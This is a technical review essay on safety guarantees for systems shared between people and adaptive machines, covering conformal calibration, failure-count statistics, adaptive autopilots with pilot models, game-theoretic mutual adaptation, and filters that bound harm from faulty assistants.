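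This works if the new encounter is *exchangeable* with the recorded ones, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the K + 1 ranks. With 99 recorded encounters, the chance that the new error exceeds every recorded error is at most 1 in 100, so the largest recorded error gives 99% coverage. The minimum is 99 encounters, because with 98 the formula requires the 99th smallest of 98 errors, which does not exist.

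The same procedure can correct a learned value function. Each score is then the amount by which the network overestimated the smallest margin in a run.

Each run supplies only one score, however many measurements it contains, because successive moments of a drive resemble each other. Drives by the same person also resemble each other, so ninety-nine drives by three people provide a lot of information about those three but much less about a fourth.

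A guarantee's usefulness also depends on which error it limits. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses only successful runs to calibrate a failure detector for a two-armed robot. If new normal runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, the detector raises a false alarm in at most a chosen share of them. This guarantee does not limit how many real failures the detector misses, which is what someone standing next to the robot would want to know.

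### How many runs a claim needs

The 99% in the example is an average over all the sets of 99 encounters the engineers might have recorded. The chance that the largest error in their actual set covers less than 99% of future encounters is 0.99⁹⁹, or about 37%.

A maker needs more data to be more confident that its one calibration data set is not misleading. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) gives the condition as δ ≥ (1 − α)ⁿ, where α is the permitted error rate, δ is the permitted chance that the calibration data mislead, and n is the number of runs. An error rate of 1% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires at least 299 runs.

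The same arithmetic applies to counting failures directly. If a system fails in 1% of runs, it gets through 300 runs without a failure about 5% of the time. A maker who observes 300 clean runs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. After n clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Counting failures directly requires much more testing when accidents are rare. To show a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in ten million hours, the maker needs about 30 million failure-free hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would take 3.4 years to accumulate them. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 47 million hours. Strictly speaking, any software change that might affect safety restarts the count, so direct counting is nearly hopeless for a system that keeps adapting.

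### When a new assistant changes the person

Conformal prediction and failure counts both assume that the next drive comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. With a person in the loop, releasing the product can itself break this assumption, because the calibration data come from people who used the old assistant or none. If the new assistant leads drivers to brake later for the hairpin, the recorded drives will contain too few examples of late braking. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* lists operator behaviour, along with hardware wear and sensor drift, among the reasons conformal guarantees "do not strictly hold for deployment data".

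*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes a general theorem on how much coverage a system can lose when deployment differs from data collection. The result depends only on how the distribution of errors changes, whatever the cause. But the maker would have to know the size of that change before release.

Another approach gives more weight to recorded runs that are more likely under the new conditions. This requires estimating how much more or less likely each run has become. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that such quantities are hard to evaluate, especially with many variables, and that this has limited the use of these methods in practice.

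Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, recalibrate the safety margin repeatedly. A vehicle drives with its current margin, the engineers record how others respond, and they calculate a new margin from those recordings. Binny and Dixit prove that the margin settles if every change in it leads, through other people's reactions, to a smaller change in the next margin, and the guarantee applies once the margin has settled.

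In simulations with two vehicles, a single calibration on 1,000 runs prevented every collision but made the vehicle so cautious that it sometimes got stuck, and it succeeded in only 90.5% of runs. Four rounds of calibration on 250 runs each raised the success rate to 96.5%, with collisions in 0.5% of runs. With three vehicles, the single calibration was not cautious enough, and vehicles strayed outside their predicted regions 40.4% of the time, against a target of 10%. Repeated calibration cut this to 11.0%, and to 7.1% when the researchers also retrained the predictor.

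However, when the version without retraining ran for more rounds, the margins began to change again, so it had not settled. In a real product, people would also be driving with the intermediate versions, which have no guarantee.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) provides a safety guarantee for every version of the car's policy. The method starts with a version that is already safe by a wide margin. After each batch of runs, it calculates the conformal error bound q for the current version. Before switching to the next version, it adds an allowance to q for how much people might change their behavior in response. This allowance is the largest change in the car's commands multiplied by β, an upper limit on how far a pedestrian's path can shift per unit of change in those commands.

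Narrowing the margin changes the car's commands, which can in turn change the pedestrian's path. The number κ combines both effects and limits how far the path can shift for each metre of change in the margin. If the current margin is r and the recorded pedestrians deviated by no more than a smaller distance q at the required rate, the next margin is (q + κr)/(1 + κ). For example, if r is 2 metres, q is 1 metre and κ is 0.5, the car may reduce its margin to 1.33 metres, but not to 1 metre. The extra 0.33 metres covers the pedestrians' possible response to a margin 0.67 metres narrower. The next batch of recordings may justify a further cut.

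The researchers simulated a car and a pedestrian, with a target of 90% coverage and 1,000 runs per batch. With the allowance, coverage stayed at the target while the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres. When they recalibrated without it, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early batches and recovered only after the margin stabilised. In a simulation with small drones, leaving out the allowance did no harm. The other drones had all learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour.

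These results show that ignoring people's reactions can invalidate a conformal guarantee, at least in simulation, but they are much weaker evidence that the repair would work with people. The simulated pedestrian followed an equation, walking at a steady speed and moving away from the car by a fixed rule, plus some noise. Such an equation has a constant like β, but nobody has derived one for a person, and a useful one may not exist. For example, a driver who notices that the assistant never misses an obstacle might stop watching the road, a very large change in behaviour after a small change in the software. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest that engineers could estimate β from data, but the data would include only reactions that have already occurred.

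The method also assumes that people keep responding by the same rule. If drivers come to trust an assistant over six months, their behaviour can change while the software stays the same, and the allowance for a software change would be zero.

Cherenson and Panagou have extended the approach to teams of robots that react to each other. Engineers can derive limits on these reactions from the robots' dynamics and algorithms, information they don't have about a driver.

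Even without a valid β, the procedure is a sensible way to introduce an assistant. A maker can release the assistant with wide margins, record what people do, and narrow the margins slowly. But the maker cannot attach a probability to the result unless it can justify a limit on how strongly people will react.

### Systems that keep adapting

A safety filter can still work while the controller keeps learning, but changes in the facts the filter relies on, such as brake strength, are harder to handle.

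*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) handles this by leaving some quantities unspecified in the safety proof for a *shield*, or safety filter, and estimating them during use. In one example, a train must stop before a given point. When the controller commands an acceleration u, the train actually accelerates at θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown constants. The designer proves in advance, using software that checks each step of the proof, that the shield keeps the train from passing the point for any correct bounds on θ and φ. During the journey, the train's software measures the actual acceleration and uses statistical inference to tighten the bounds.

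Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s and the shield can initially rely on braking of only 0.5 m/s², so it must reserve 900 metres for stopping. If measurements later raise the guaranteed braking to 0.85 m/s², 529 metres are enough, and the shield can let the train keep its speed for longer. The train could pass the point only if one of the inferred bounds was wrong, and the designer limits the probability of that in advance.

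This covers constants that are unknown but fixed. Another version covers a track whose slope varies from place to place, provided the designer knows a limit on how quickly it varies. The shield uses this limit to loosen the bound as the train moves away from where it took a measurement. Both versions assume that the equations have the right form and that the sensor noise follows a bell curve of known width. In the version with fixed constants, the bounds only tighten, so the proof does not cover brakes that fade on a long descent. The drone filter of Fisac and colleagues handles such changes better, because it becomes more cautious when new measurements contradict its model.

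Sahin and colleagues instead trained a single network for many conditions, giving it the shape of the track, the grip of the road and the size of unexpected disturbances as inputs. In simulation, a filter trained for only one level of grip, 0.92, let the car leave the track in every trial at grips of 0.4 and 0.6. The network that received the correct grip value kept the car on the track in all 30 trials at each level, even on track shapes absent from its training data. By the arithmetic above, 30 trials without a failure are still consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10% at any one level.

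At a true grip of 0.92, at least 40% of trials failed when Sahin and colleagues gave the network a value that was wrong by 0.20 in either direction, and about 90% failed when the error was 0.30. Underestimating the grip was dangerous too, although engineers often assume that a pessimistic estimate is safe. The filter's corrections, which suited a slippery road, could take the car off the track when the tyres gripped better than expected. On the full-size car, the filter kept the professional driver inside the corridor in every session, but the researchers tested only errors of up to 0.12.

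This network's inputs describe the road and the car, and the unknowns in Feng and colleagues' examples describe a train and its track. An engineer could try to treat a driver the same way, for example by making the driver's longest reaction time an unknown constant and estimating it from each response to a warning. The bound would tighten while the driver stayed alert and remain tight after the driver stopped paying attention.

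## Proofs that include a model of the person

If an engineer can write down an equation for the person, a proof can cover the person and the machine as one system, without treating the person as an adversary or a source of random samples. Aircraft engineers, who have written equations for pilots since the 1950s, have taken this approach furthest. They would like to use adaptive autopilots that keep a damaged aircraft flyable, but these are still uncommon in piloted aircraft. Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, attribute this to the way the autopilots interact with pilots, which caused problems in several flight tests.

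### An autopilot that adjusts itself

Most of these proofs concern *model reference adaptive control*, a method that engineers at MIT described for aircraft in 1958. The designer writes a *reference model*, a set of equations for how the aircraft should respond to a command. During flight, the autopilot runs these equations and subtracts the model's state from the aircraft's actual state to get the *error signal*. An adjustment rule then changes the autopilot's gains, the numbers that set how strongly it reacts to each measurement, in a direction that should shrink the error.

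A version with one variable shows how this works. Suppose an aircraft's pitch rate x changes at the rate

ẋ = ax + u

where u is the elevator command and nobody knows a, perhaps because of damage. The designer wants the aircraft to behave like the reference model ẋᵣ = −2xᵣ + 2c, where c is the pilot's command. If a were known, u = −(a + 2)x + 2c would achieve this exactly. Since it isn't, the autopilot uses u = −gx + 2c and keeps adjusting the gain g by the rule

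ġ = γxe

where e = x − xᵣ is the error signal and γ is the *learning rate*.

Engineers prove that this works using the quantity V = e² + (g − a − 2)²/γ, which combines the error with the gain's distance from its ideal value. In V's rate of change, the terms containing the unknown a cancel, leaving −4e². V therefore never rises, so neither the error nor the gain can grow without limit, whatever the value of a. The argument for a real aircraft is the same, with matrices in place of single numbers.

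However, the proof concerns only the difference between the aircraft and the reference model. The reference model's motion depends on c, which the pilot chooses after seeing what the aircraft does. If the pilot's corrections make the reference model swing more and more widely, the aircraft can follow it while the error signal stays small.

### Equations for a pilot

The simplest model of a driver following another car is a pure delay between seeing something and acting on it. Pilot models usually add three more constants. In the Neal–Smith model, the pilot watches the gap q between the desired and the actual pitch angle and produces a command c according to

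T₁ċ(t) + c(t) = k[q(t − τ) + T₂q̇(t − τ)]

The delay τ is the pilot's reaction time. The gain k sets how strongly the pilot responds to a given gap. The lead T₂ represents anticipation by making the pilot respond to how fast the gap is changing as well as to its size. The lag T₁ makes the command build up gradually. If k is 5 and the gap stays at 2°, the pilot's command will build up to 10°.

Many pilot models descend from experiments that the engineer Duane McRuer published from the late 1950s onwards. McRuer's *crossover model* rests on the finding that pilots adjust their behaviour to suit the machine, in such a way that pilot and machine together always behave in roughly the same manner. The machine moves towards the target at a speed proportional to the gap the pilot saw one delay ago:

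ẏ(t) = ω[r(t − τ) − y(t − τ)]

Here y is the machine's position, r is the target and ω is called the crossover frequency.

In *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model*, Tohidi and Yildiz (2020) fitted curves to older measurements of ω. For a target that moves at up to 1.5 radians per second, the curves give an ω of about 5.1 per second when the stick sets the machine's position, 4.5 when it sets the speed, and 3.2 when it sets the acceleration. People evidently correct less strongly when the machine is harder to control.

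The delay gives them good reason to. The crossover equation settles only if ωτ is less than π/2, so with ω at 4.5, the delay has to be under 0.35 seconds. If it is longer, the pilot is still pushing after the aircraft has passed the target, and each swing is larger than the one before. The average delay in Tohidi and Yildiz's experiment was 0.3 seconds, only 0.05 seconds below that limit. Someone whose delay grew to 0.4 seconds would have to bring ω below 3.9.

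Researchers still disagree about which equations describe people best. *Fractional Order Modeling of Human Operator Behavior with Second Order Controlled Plant* (2016) calls the question open and proposes another kind of model.

### When the whole loop settles

*Stability limit of human-in-the-loop model reference adaptive control architectures* (Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, 2018) works out when an adaptive autopilot and a pilot are stable together. It splits the problem into an inner loop, with the aircraft and the autopilot, and an outer loop, with the pilot and the reference model. The error signal and the gains in the inner loop stay bounded whatever the pilot does, by the argument above.

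For the outer loop, they substituted the pilot's equation into the reference model. If φ lists the states of the reference model and of the pilot model, the result has the form

φ̇(t) = A₀φ(t) + A₁φ(t − τ) + bounded terms

The matrices A₀ and A₁ contain the constants of the pilot model and the reference model. To find out whether φ can grow, engineers look for motions proportional to eˢᵗ, which exist when

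det(sI − A₀ − A₁e^(−τs)) = 0

Each root s corresponds to a motion that grows if the real part of s is positive and dies away if it is negative. Because of the delay, there are infinitely many roots, but standard software can find the one with the largest real part. Yucelen and colleagues proved that if every root has a negative real part, all signals in the loop stay bounded and the error signal goes to zero.

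Neither the learning rate γ nor the damage to the aircraft appears in this condition, because a successful adaptive autopilot makes the aircraft behave like the reference model. In the long run, the pilot is in effect flying the reference model. If the pilot can't fly it stably, tuning the adaptation won't help, and the designer has to change the reference model.

Yucelen and colleagues also studied when a loop is stable for every possible delay. In the usual case, where the pilot and autopilot aim at the same quantity, this requires the pilot's gain k to be less than 1. In their simulations, gains of 0.5 and 0.95 passed the full test and 1.05 failed.

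A pilot with such a low gain would not fly well. Suppose the pilot wants a pitch angle of 6°. With k = 5, the aircraft settles at 5°, because the remaining gap of 1° multiplied by 5 gives the command needed to hold it there. With k = 1 it settles at 3°, and with any lower gain it settles less than halfway to the target. In this model, the pilot can be safe under every delay only with a gain too low to bring the aircraft close to the target.

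### A pilot and a Boeing 747

For pilots with higher gains, stability depends on the length of the delay. The same group's *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions* (2017) calculates the longest delay that keeps the system stable for a Boeing 747 in cruise, flown by a pilot with a gain of 5, a lead of 1 second and a lag of 5 seconds.

Yucelen and colleagues mainly varied the *control-effort weight*, trying values from 0 to 50. Engineers often choose an autopilot's basic gains by minimising a sum of pitch errors and elevator use, and this weight sets how much elevator use counts in that sum. A higher weight produces a gentler autopilot, and therefore a different reference model.

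| Pilot's delay | What happens as the control-effort weight rises |
| --- | --- |
| Below 0.386 s | Stable at every weight |
| From 0.386 s to 0.551 s | Stable, then unstable, then stable again |
| Above 0.551 s | Unstable at low weights, stable at high ones |

The middle row could easily mislead a test team. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the loop is stable at a light weight and at a heavy one but unstable at a weight of 10. Engineers who tried only the light and heavy weights might reasonably assume that every weight in between was stable. At a weight of 10, the loop is stable if the delay is 0.2 seconds.

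At this delay, stability also depends on two other weights in the cost function. Raising the weight on pitch angle from 1 to above about 1.7 made the loop stable for every control-effort weight tested. Lowering the weight on accumulated pitch error from 2.5 to below about 1.5 had the same effect. An autopilot that corrects accumulated error more aggressively seems to tolerate less delay from the pilot.

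A real pilot's delay varies. If a pilot reacts in 0.35 seconds at the start of a flight, the loop is stable with all of these autopilots. If fatigue lengthens the delay to 0.5 seconds, stability depends on a number the designer chose beforehand. A surprise may both lengthen the delay and raise the gain, since people tend to make stronger corrections when a task demands more attention, as Tohidi and Yildiz note. Yucelen and colleagues found that, with a weight of 10 and a delay of 0.5 seconds, the loop was stable at a gain of 4 and unstable at a gain of 5.

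The designer can allow for some of this by choosing a weight that passes the test for a range of delays and gains. High weights passed at all the delays in the example, though they probably make the aircraft more sluggish. But the theorem assumes that the delay stays fixed. A changing delay can destabilise a loop that would be stable at each of those delays separately, so checking them one at a time doesn't prove that the loop is stable when the delay varies. Another problem is that an adaptive autopilot is most useful just after something has broken, when a pilot is most likely to be startled and least likely to match a model fitted to routine flying.

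### What boundedness leaves out

Even if the pilot matched the model perfectly, the theorem would establish stability but not safety, because it puts no limit on how far the nose swings before it settles. Yucelen and colleagues used their simulations only to check the stability predictions and left the size of the swings to future research.

In the one-variable autopilot, V never rises, so if the error e starts at zero, it can never exceed the gain's initial distance from its ideal value divided by √γ. With a gain that starts 3 units away, the limit is 3 when γ is 1 and 0.3 when γ is 100. The learning rate therefore has a large effect on how far the aircraft can stray, even though it doesn't affect whether the loop is stable. But to calculate this limit in advance, the designer has to assume a limit on how badly damaged the aircraft can be. The result also covers only the distance from the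 reference model, which may itself be swinging. And the designer can't make γ enormous, because gains that change very fast tend to make the elevator oscillate.

The elevator's range of movement is also limited. When Yucelen and colleagues doubled the mismatch between the aircraft and its model, the tracking hardly changed, but the controller had to use the elevator more. Their theorem doesn't limit how much. In *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots*, Eraslan, Yildiz and Annaswamy (2019) describe an adaptive autopilot that scales back its command and makes the reference model less demanding when the elevator nears its limit. For an aircraft that is stable without any control, they report that all signals stay bounded from any starting point. For any other aircraft, this holds only if the starting conditions and the autopilot's gains lie within a limited region. Severe damage could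 put the aircraft outside that region.

In one scheme, the pilot helps the autopilot stay away from its limits. A display shows the pilot how much control capacity is left. When it runs low, the pilot gives the autopilot an estimate of how much effectiveness the controls have lost and a number that sets how far the autopilot should relax its demands. In simulator trials with an airline pilot and several students, this reduced tracking errors and left more control capacity unused. But the proof covers only the autopilot and the aircraft, and does not extend to a pilot who supplies a bad estimate.

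Limits on the pilot's stick have the opposite effect on the mathematics. Habboush and Yildiz point out that a stick has a limited range, so the command it sends to the autopilot is always bounded. In their model, where the elevator has no limits of its own, this alone keeps every signal in the inner loop bounded for any pilot, including one who panics. Boundedness is a weak requirement, though, so the result improves less on the theorem of Yucelen and colleagues than it seems to. The signals stay bounded even if a pilot repeatedly slams the stick from one stop to the other. An oscillation that has stopped growing can still be fatal, as in the 1967 crash of the X-15 rocket plane, which had an adaptive controller.

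### Pilots who adapt

The pilot in these proofs never learns, even though McRuer found that pilots change their behaviour to suit the machine. Tohidi and Yildiz therefore described the pilot using model reference adaptive control, with the crossover equation as the reference model. When the machine changes, the pilot notices that it responds differently and adjusts their own gains until the familiar response returns. Tohidi and Yildiz proved that this process converges if the pilot's delay is short enough.

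They then compared the model with 11 students, who used a joystick to keep a moving marker on target. After 70 seconds, the relation between the joystick and the marker changed. They tested three types of machine, each with a sudden and a gradual change. In one version, the marker suddenly became 50% more sensitive to the joystick and slower to settle. In the case they plotted in detail, the model's predicted path nearly always stayed between the highest and lowest of the students' paths and was reasonably close to their average.

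They also tested whether the average difference between the model and the students was zero, and in all six cases the data were consistent with that. This test is weak because it averages the difference over a whole run, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The target moved back and forth around zero, so a model that predicted no movement might well have passed. The comparison of the paths is better evidence, but it comes from 11 people using a laptop and a joystick, none of whom was in danger.

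The next step was to combine an adapting pilot with an adapting autopilot. Habboush and Yildiz first did this without a reaction delay in *An adaptive human pilot model for adaptively controlled systems* (2021). The delay makes the problem harder because, to act correctly, the pilot has to predict where the aircraft will be when an action takes effect, while the autopilot is changing how the aircraft responds. In their 2022 paper, the pilot makes this prediction using estimates that improve over time.

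They proved that all the signals stay bounded up to some maximum delay. In the theorem for a fixed pilot, this maximum did not depend on any learning rate, but here it depends on the pilot's. The faster the pilot learns, the shorter the maximum delay. For a pilot who already learns fast, doubling the learning rate cuts the maximum delay to roughly a quarter, because the condition contains the squares of the rates. A pilot who learns slowly can have a longer delay but will follow the target less accurately. This suggests that training pilots to adapt as quickly as possible could be a mistake, at least for pilots who resemble the model.

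The proof doesn't give a numerical maximum delay for any actual aircraft, so it doesn't establish whether a typical pilot's delay of about 0.3 seconds is short enough. It also assumes that pilots are thoroughly familiar with the undamaged aircraft, which is reasonable for professionals, and that they know their own delay, which is harder to accept, especially when a pilot is tired.

Habboush and Yildiz simulated the model on a 747 whose elevator loses 40% of its effectiveness after 35 seconds. With the autopilot's learning rate at 1, the aircraft followed its target well. At 0.01, tracking was much worse and the pilot's commands oscillated rapidly between the limits of the stick. The earlier stability condition does not include the learning rate, so a designer using only that condition would have had no reason to prefer either value.

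The journal version, *An Adaptive Human Pilot Model With Reaction Time Delay* (May 2026), presents the model as a way to evaluate adaptive controllers in simulation. That is probably its best use for now, because a simulated pilot who adapts can cheaply expose bad designs before a flight test, even if the proof is too abstract to certify a good one.

### Where mutual adaptation settles

When a person and a machine both adapt, each with its own goal, they are playing a game in the mathematical sense. Game theory predicts where they will settle, which depends on how quickly the machine adapts.

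Suppose a worker lifts loads with a powered exoskeleton, where the worker contributes a force h and the machine a force m. The worker wants the total to be 3 but dislikes effort, and so tries to minimize (h + m − 3)² + h². The machine always adjusts m towards h.

If the machine adjusts very slowly, the worker treats its force as fixed and responds as well as they can. Both settle at a force of 1, and the worker's cost is 2. This is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own action.

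If the machine adjusts almost instantly, the worker discovers that it matches each extra unit of effort. Extra effort is now worth more, so the worker raises h to 1.2. The total rises to 2.4 and the worker's cost falls to 1.8. This is a *Stackelberg equilibrium* with the worker as leader, meaning that the worker takes the machine's response into account when choosing. The worker's preferences and the machine's goal are the same in both cases.

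Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested this prediction with 20 people. Each person moved a mouse or a finger to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height also depended on a hidden machine, which adjusted its action to reduce its own cost function. People ended up near the Nash equilibrium when the machine adapted slowest, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader when it adapted fastest.

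Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift with people recruited online, in groups of 30. They also varied the cost display. One group saw only their present cost, as a circle that grew and shrank. Another saw a small map of what their cost would be if they moved slightly in any direction while the machine stayed put. The map shifted the outcome towards the Nash equilibrium, which makes sense, since it shows costs as if the machine were fixed.

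These tasks were artificial. The researchers told people exactly what to minimise, and each trial in Isa and colleagues' study lasted 25 seconds. Still, the results are a problem for proofs that assume a fixed pilot. The stability condition of Yucelen and colleagues includes the pilot's gain but not the learning rate, and people evidently behave differently with a fast-learning machine than with a slow one. The learning rate may therefore affect stability through the pilot. An engineer who measured pilots with one version of an autopilot and then sped up its adaptation might have to measure them again.

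In two more experiments, again with 20 people each, Chasnov and colleagues let the machine learn how the person responded to it. In the first, the machine repeatedly estimated people's reactions and chose its best reply to that estimate. People and machine moved towards a point where each side's expectations about the other were correct, and this point favoured the people.

The machine then experimented with how strongly it reacted to the person and kept whatever changes lowered its own cost. Over about ten rounds, the outcome moved from the human-led equilibrium to the machine's optimum, at the people's expense. At every stage, people still responded about as well as they could to the situation they faced. The exoskeleton example shows how this is possible. If the exoskeleton stops matching the worker and contributes nothing, the worker's best choice is to raise their effort from 1.2 to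 1.5. A machine that benefited from people working harder could discover this by trial and error, without any model of what they want.

An assistant with a well-chosen goal could use the same method to help someone, for instance by encouraging a patient to use a weak arm. But the method is a problem for safety proofs, because the machine can push the person's behaviour outside the range that anyone has measured.

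Varga (2024), in *Toward Adaptive Cooperation*, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which the designer needs to know the person's goals to design the automation, but those goals change with the automation. Varga's software therefore keeps estimating the person's behaviour during use. It infers the person's gains from recent actions, works out which goals would explain them, and redesigns the automation's own gains to suit. In a simulation of a road-maintenance vehicle, the operator's main gain suddenly fell from 3.16 to 0.72, the kind of change the software is meant to detect and compensate for.

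The software also has to set how quickly it forgets old data. Forgetting too slowly leaves it designing for how the person used to behave, and forgetting too quickly may keep its estimates from settling. At each step, it is supposed to check that the vehicle would be stable with the current gains of the person and the automation. The check assumes that these gains will stay constant, but the method is meant for cases where they change, and a system with changing gains can pass the check at every instant and still be unstable.

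## Guarantees measured against the unaided person

A relative guarantee limits only the harm that an assistant adds to what the person would have caused alone. For example, a pilot's own corrections can make an aircraft swing more and more widely, which is a problem for any proof about the pilot and autopilot together. A relative guarantee for the autopilot can still hold if the pilot would have had the same trouble without it.

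Measuring safety against the unaided person is a weaker aim, but it is attractive for learned systems because the proof can cover an assistant that nobody fully understands, as long as something can always cut the assistant off and leave the person to manage without it.

### Limits the person can meet alone

An ordinary barrier function requires only that some available command keeps the machine inside the permitted set. Uzun and Yildiz use a stricter version, which they introduced in 2025 and call an *arbitration barrier function* ("arbitration" means deciding how person and assistant divide control). It is a function b that is non-negative on the permitted set and satisfies, everywhere in that set,

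ḃ + α(b) ≥ 0 when the assistant's command is zero

Here ḃ is the rate at which b changes and α(b) is the fastest permitted decrease, like kh in the example of the car and the queue. A filter applies the command closest to the assistant's proposal that satisfies every such limit. A command of zero always satisfies them all, so a permitted command exists however many limits the designer adds. The filter changes only the assistant's command, which leaves final authority with the pilot.

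The drawback is that these limits can only require what the unaided person already achieves, which rules out the barrier function for the car and the queue. At 20 m/s and 35 metres from the queue, the car has 10 metres to spare, and with k at one per second, this margin may shrink by at most 10 metres per second. If the driver holds their speed and the assistant does nothing, the margin shrinks by 20 metres per second.

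Uzun and Yildiz therefore limit the pilot's *workload*, which they define as the square of the pilot's command plus the square of its rate of change. They set both an upper and a lower limit, since a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation. Both limits change during the flight because some manoeuvres take more work than others.

### Limits that drift

The earlier method calculated the workload limits from the aircraft's actual motion, which the assistant influences. If a fault makes the assistant push the nose a little harder every second, the motion changes, the limits change with it, and the filter accepts the larger push. In a simulation of such a fault, the limits shifted steadily with the corrupted motion.

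The new method simulates the same pilot flying the same aircraft without the assistant, starting from the real aircraft's state when the assistant engages. The limits depend only on this simulated flight and the pilot's target, so a faulty assistant cannot change them.

The filter also keeps the real flight close to the simulated one. Let e be the difference between their states. Both flights have the same target and the equations are linear, so the target cancels out:

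ė = Ae + By

Here y is the assistant's command, A describes how pilot and aircraft behave together, and B describes how the assistant's command affects them. If the pilot is stable alone, e decays to zero once the assistance stops. In a one-variable version, the deviation starts at zero. If it decays at a rate of 2 per second and the assistance is capped at 0.1 with unit gain, it can never exceed 0.1/2 = 0.05, because at that point the decay cancels the strongest possible push.

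The actual method combines the components of e into a single measure of size, eᵀWe, and keeps it below η², where the designer chooses η. The weights in W ensure that this measure never grows while the assistance is zero, so the limit on deviation is itself an arbitration barrier function and the method does not need a small fixed cap.

The workload limits have to leave room for deviations of this size. Uzun and Yildiz prove that the trend in workload can differ between the two flights by at most

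M = 2ηL + η²ρ

where L depends on how hard the simulated pilot is working and ρ is a constant that engineers calculate beforehand. Widening the limits according to M ensures that zero assistance always satisfies them. If the flight starts inside all the limits, it stays inside them whatever the assistant proposes, even if the assistant is a badly trained network.

### Four faults in a simulated F-16

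Uzun and Yildiz tested the filter on a simulated F-16 whose pilot tries to match a changing target pitch angle. The assistant is a copy of the pilot model and starts adding its command to the pilot's after 10 seconds. Without help, the pilot's typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.0613 radians, or 3.5°. The table gives the change in that error.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
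| --- | --- | --- |
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Replaced by a steadily growing push | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at a constant command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Reversed, so that it opposes the pilot | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| Amplified 35 times | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter removed most of the harm in every case, but with reversed assistance the pilot still did 11.1% worse than alone. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the deviation and the workload but not the tracking error. The amplified assistance made the aircraft unstable without the filter but helped when the filter was on, probably because its commands were in a useful direction and the filter reduced them to a reasonable size.

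The filter also removed more than half the benefit of good assistance, because it treats deviations towards the target the same as deviations away from it. A larger η would let through more help and more harm.

The proof assumes that the pilot's behavior follows a linear equation with known constants and is stable without assistance. It also assumes that the software is given the pilot's target and how it is changing. This is reasonable for a tracking exercise but harder to justify in ordinary flight, where the target may exist only in the pilot's head.

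The simulated pilot obeyed the same equation as the unaided copy, so the simulations tested faults in the assistant but not errors in the pilot model. In the one-variable example, if the real pilot added an unmodelled push of up to 0.06, the largest deviation would rise from 0.05 to 0.08, and switching off the assistant would not remove the extra deviation. The pilot equation also omits the pure reaction delay, which determined whether the loop was stable in the work of Yucelen and colleagues. The "unaided" pilot still gets some help, because automatic feedback stabilises the aircraft even after the assistant disengages.

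### A copilot that waits until every goal agrees

An assistant that doesn't know the person's target can still recognise some actions as bad. *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (McMahan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes *interventional diffusion assistance*, in which a copilot replaces the person's action only if its own would be better for every goal the person might have.

The copilot was tested on Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a rocket onto a landing pad that can appear in any of nine places. The copilot lets the player drift left, because that makes sense if the pad is on the left. It steps in if the player fires the main engine while the rocket is tipping over, because that is bad wherever the pad is.

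To make the comparison, McMahan and colleagues trained an expert program that could see the goal. This gave them a function Q(s, a | g), the total reward to expect if the rocket is in state s, takes action a now, and is then flown by the expert towards goal g. The copilot is a neural network that learned from 10 million of the expert's actions with the goals removed. At each step, the software compares Q for the pilot's action and the copilot's action, and uses the copilot's action if its Q is higher for every goal. When goals can lie anywhere in a region, the software checks a sample of 1,000, which takes about 3 milliseconds.

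Their main theorem covers two extremes. With a nearly perfect pilot, the assisted system does at least as well as the pilot alone. With a pilot who nearly always chooses the worst action, it does at least as well as the copilot. For everyone in between, the appendix gives a weaker bound:

J(assisted) ≥ J(pilot) − βR(γ/(1 − γ))²D

J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, and R is the range of possible rewards in one step. D measures how much the pilot's and copilot's choices differ, and β is roughly how often the copilot intervenes.

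The penalty can be very large. If γ is 0.99 and R is 1, the best and worst possible totals are 100 apart. With D at 1 and a copilot that intervenes only 1% of the time, the penalty is 98, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The penalty disappears for a nearly perfect pilot, but only because the copilot hardly ever acts.

Some penalty is unavoidable, because Q assumes that an expert takes over after the next action. The copilot might choose a fast, steep approach that an expert could finish safely, then return control to a beginner who can't.

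The proof of the second extreme also has a gap. It assumes that the copilot holds back only when the pilot's action is at least as good for every goal, but the copilot holds back as soon as the pilot's action is better for even one goal. A pilot who steers competently towards the wrong pad can therefore do very badly without the copilot ever intervening. The guarantee still holds if the pilot's actions are worse for every goal, since the copilot then does all the flying.

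The experiment is better evidence for the method than the theorem is. Eight people with no experience of the game each flew 90 attempts in each of three conditions, without knowing which condition they were in.

| | Landed on the pad | Crashed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | 14.0% | 85.8% |
| With a copilot that was always active | 68.2% | 3.6% |
| With interventional assistance | 91.7% | 8.2% |

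Interventional assistance was clearly best for landing on the pad, but the always-active copilot was safer if the failure set contains only crashes. The copilot often kept people from landing, and 13.8% of attempts with it ran out of time.

A simulated expert also kept a perfect landing record with the method, as the theorem predicts. In a separate robot-arm task, where McMahan and colleagues had trained Q on a different set of goals, an expert's rate of hitting targets fell from 19.1 to 17.9 a minute in one test. The drop is small and may be due to chance, but the guarantee depends on the software using the right goals.

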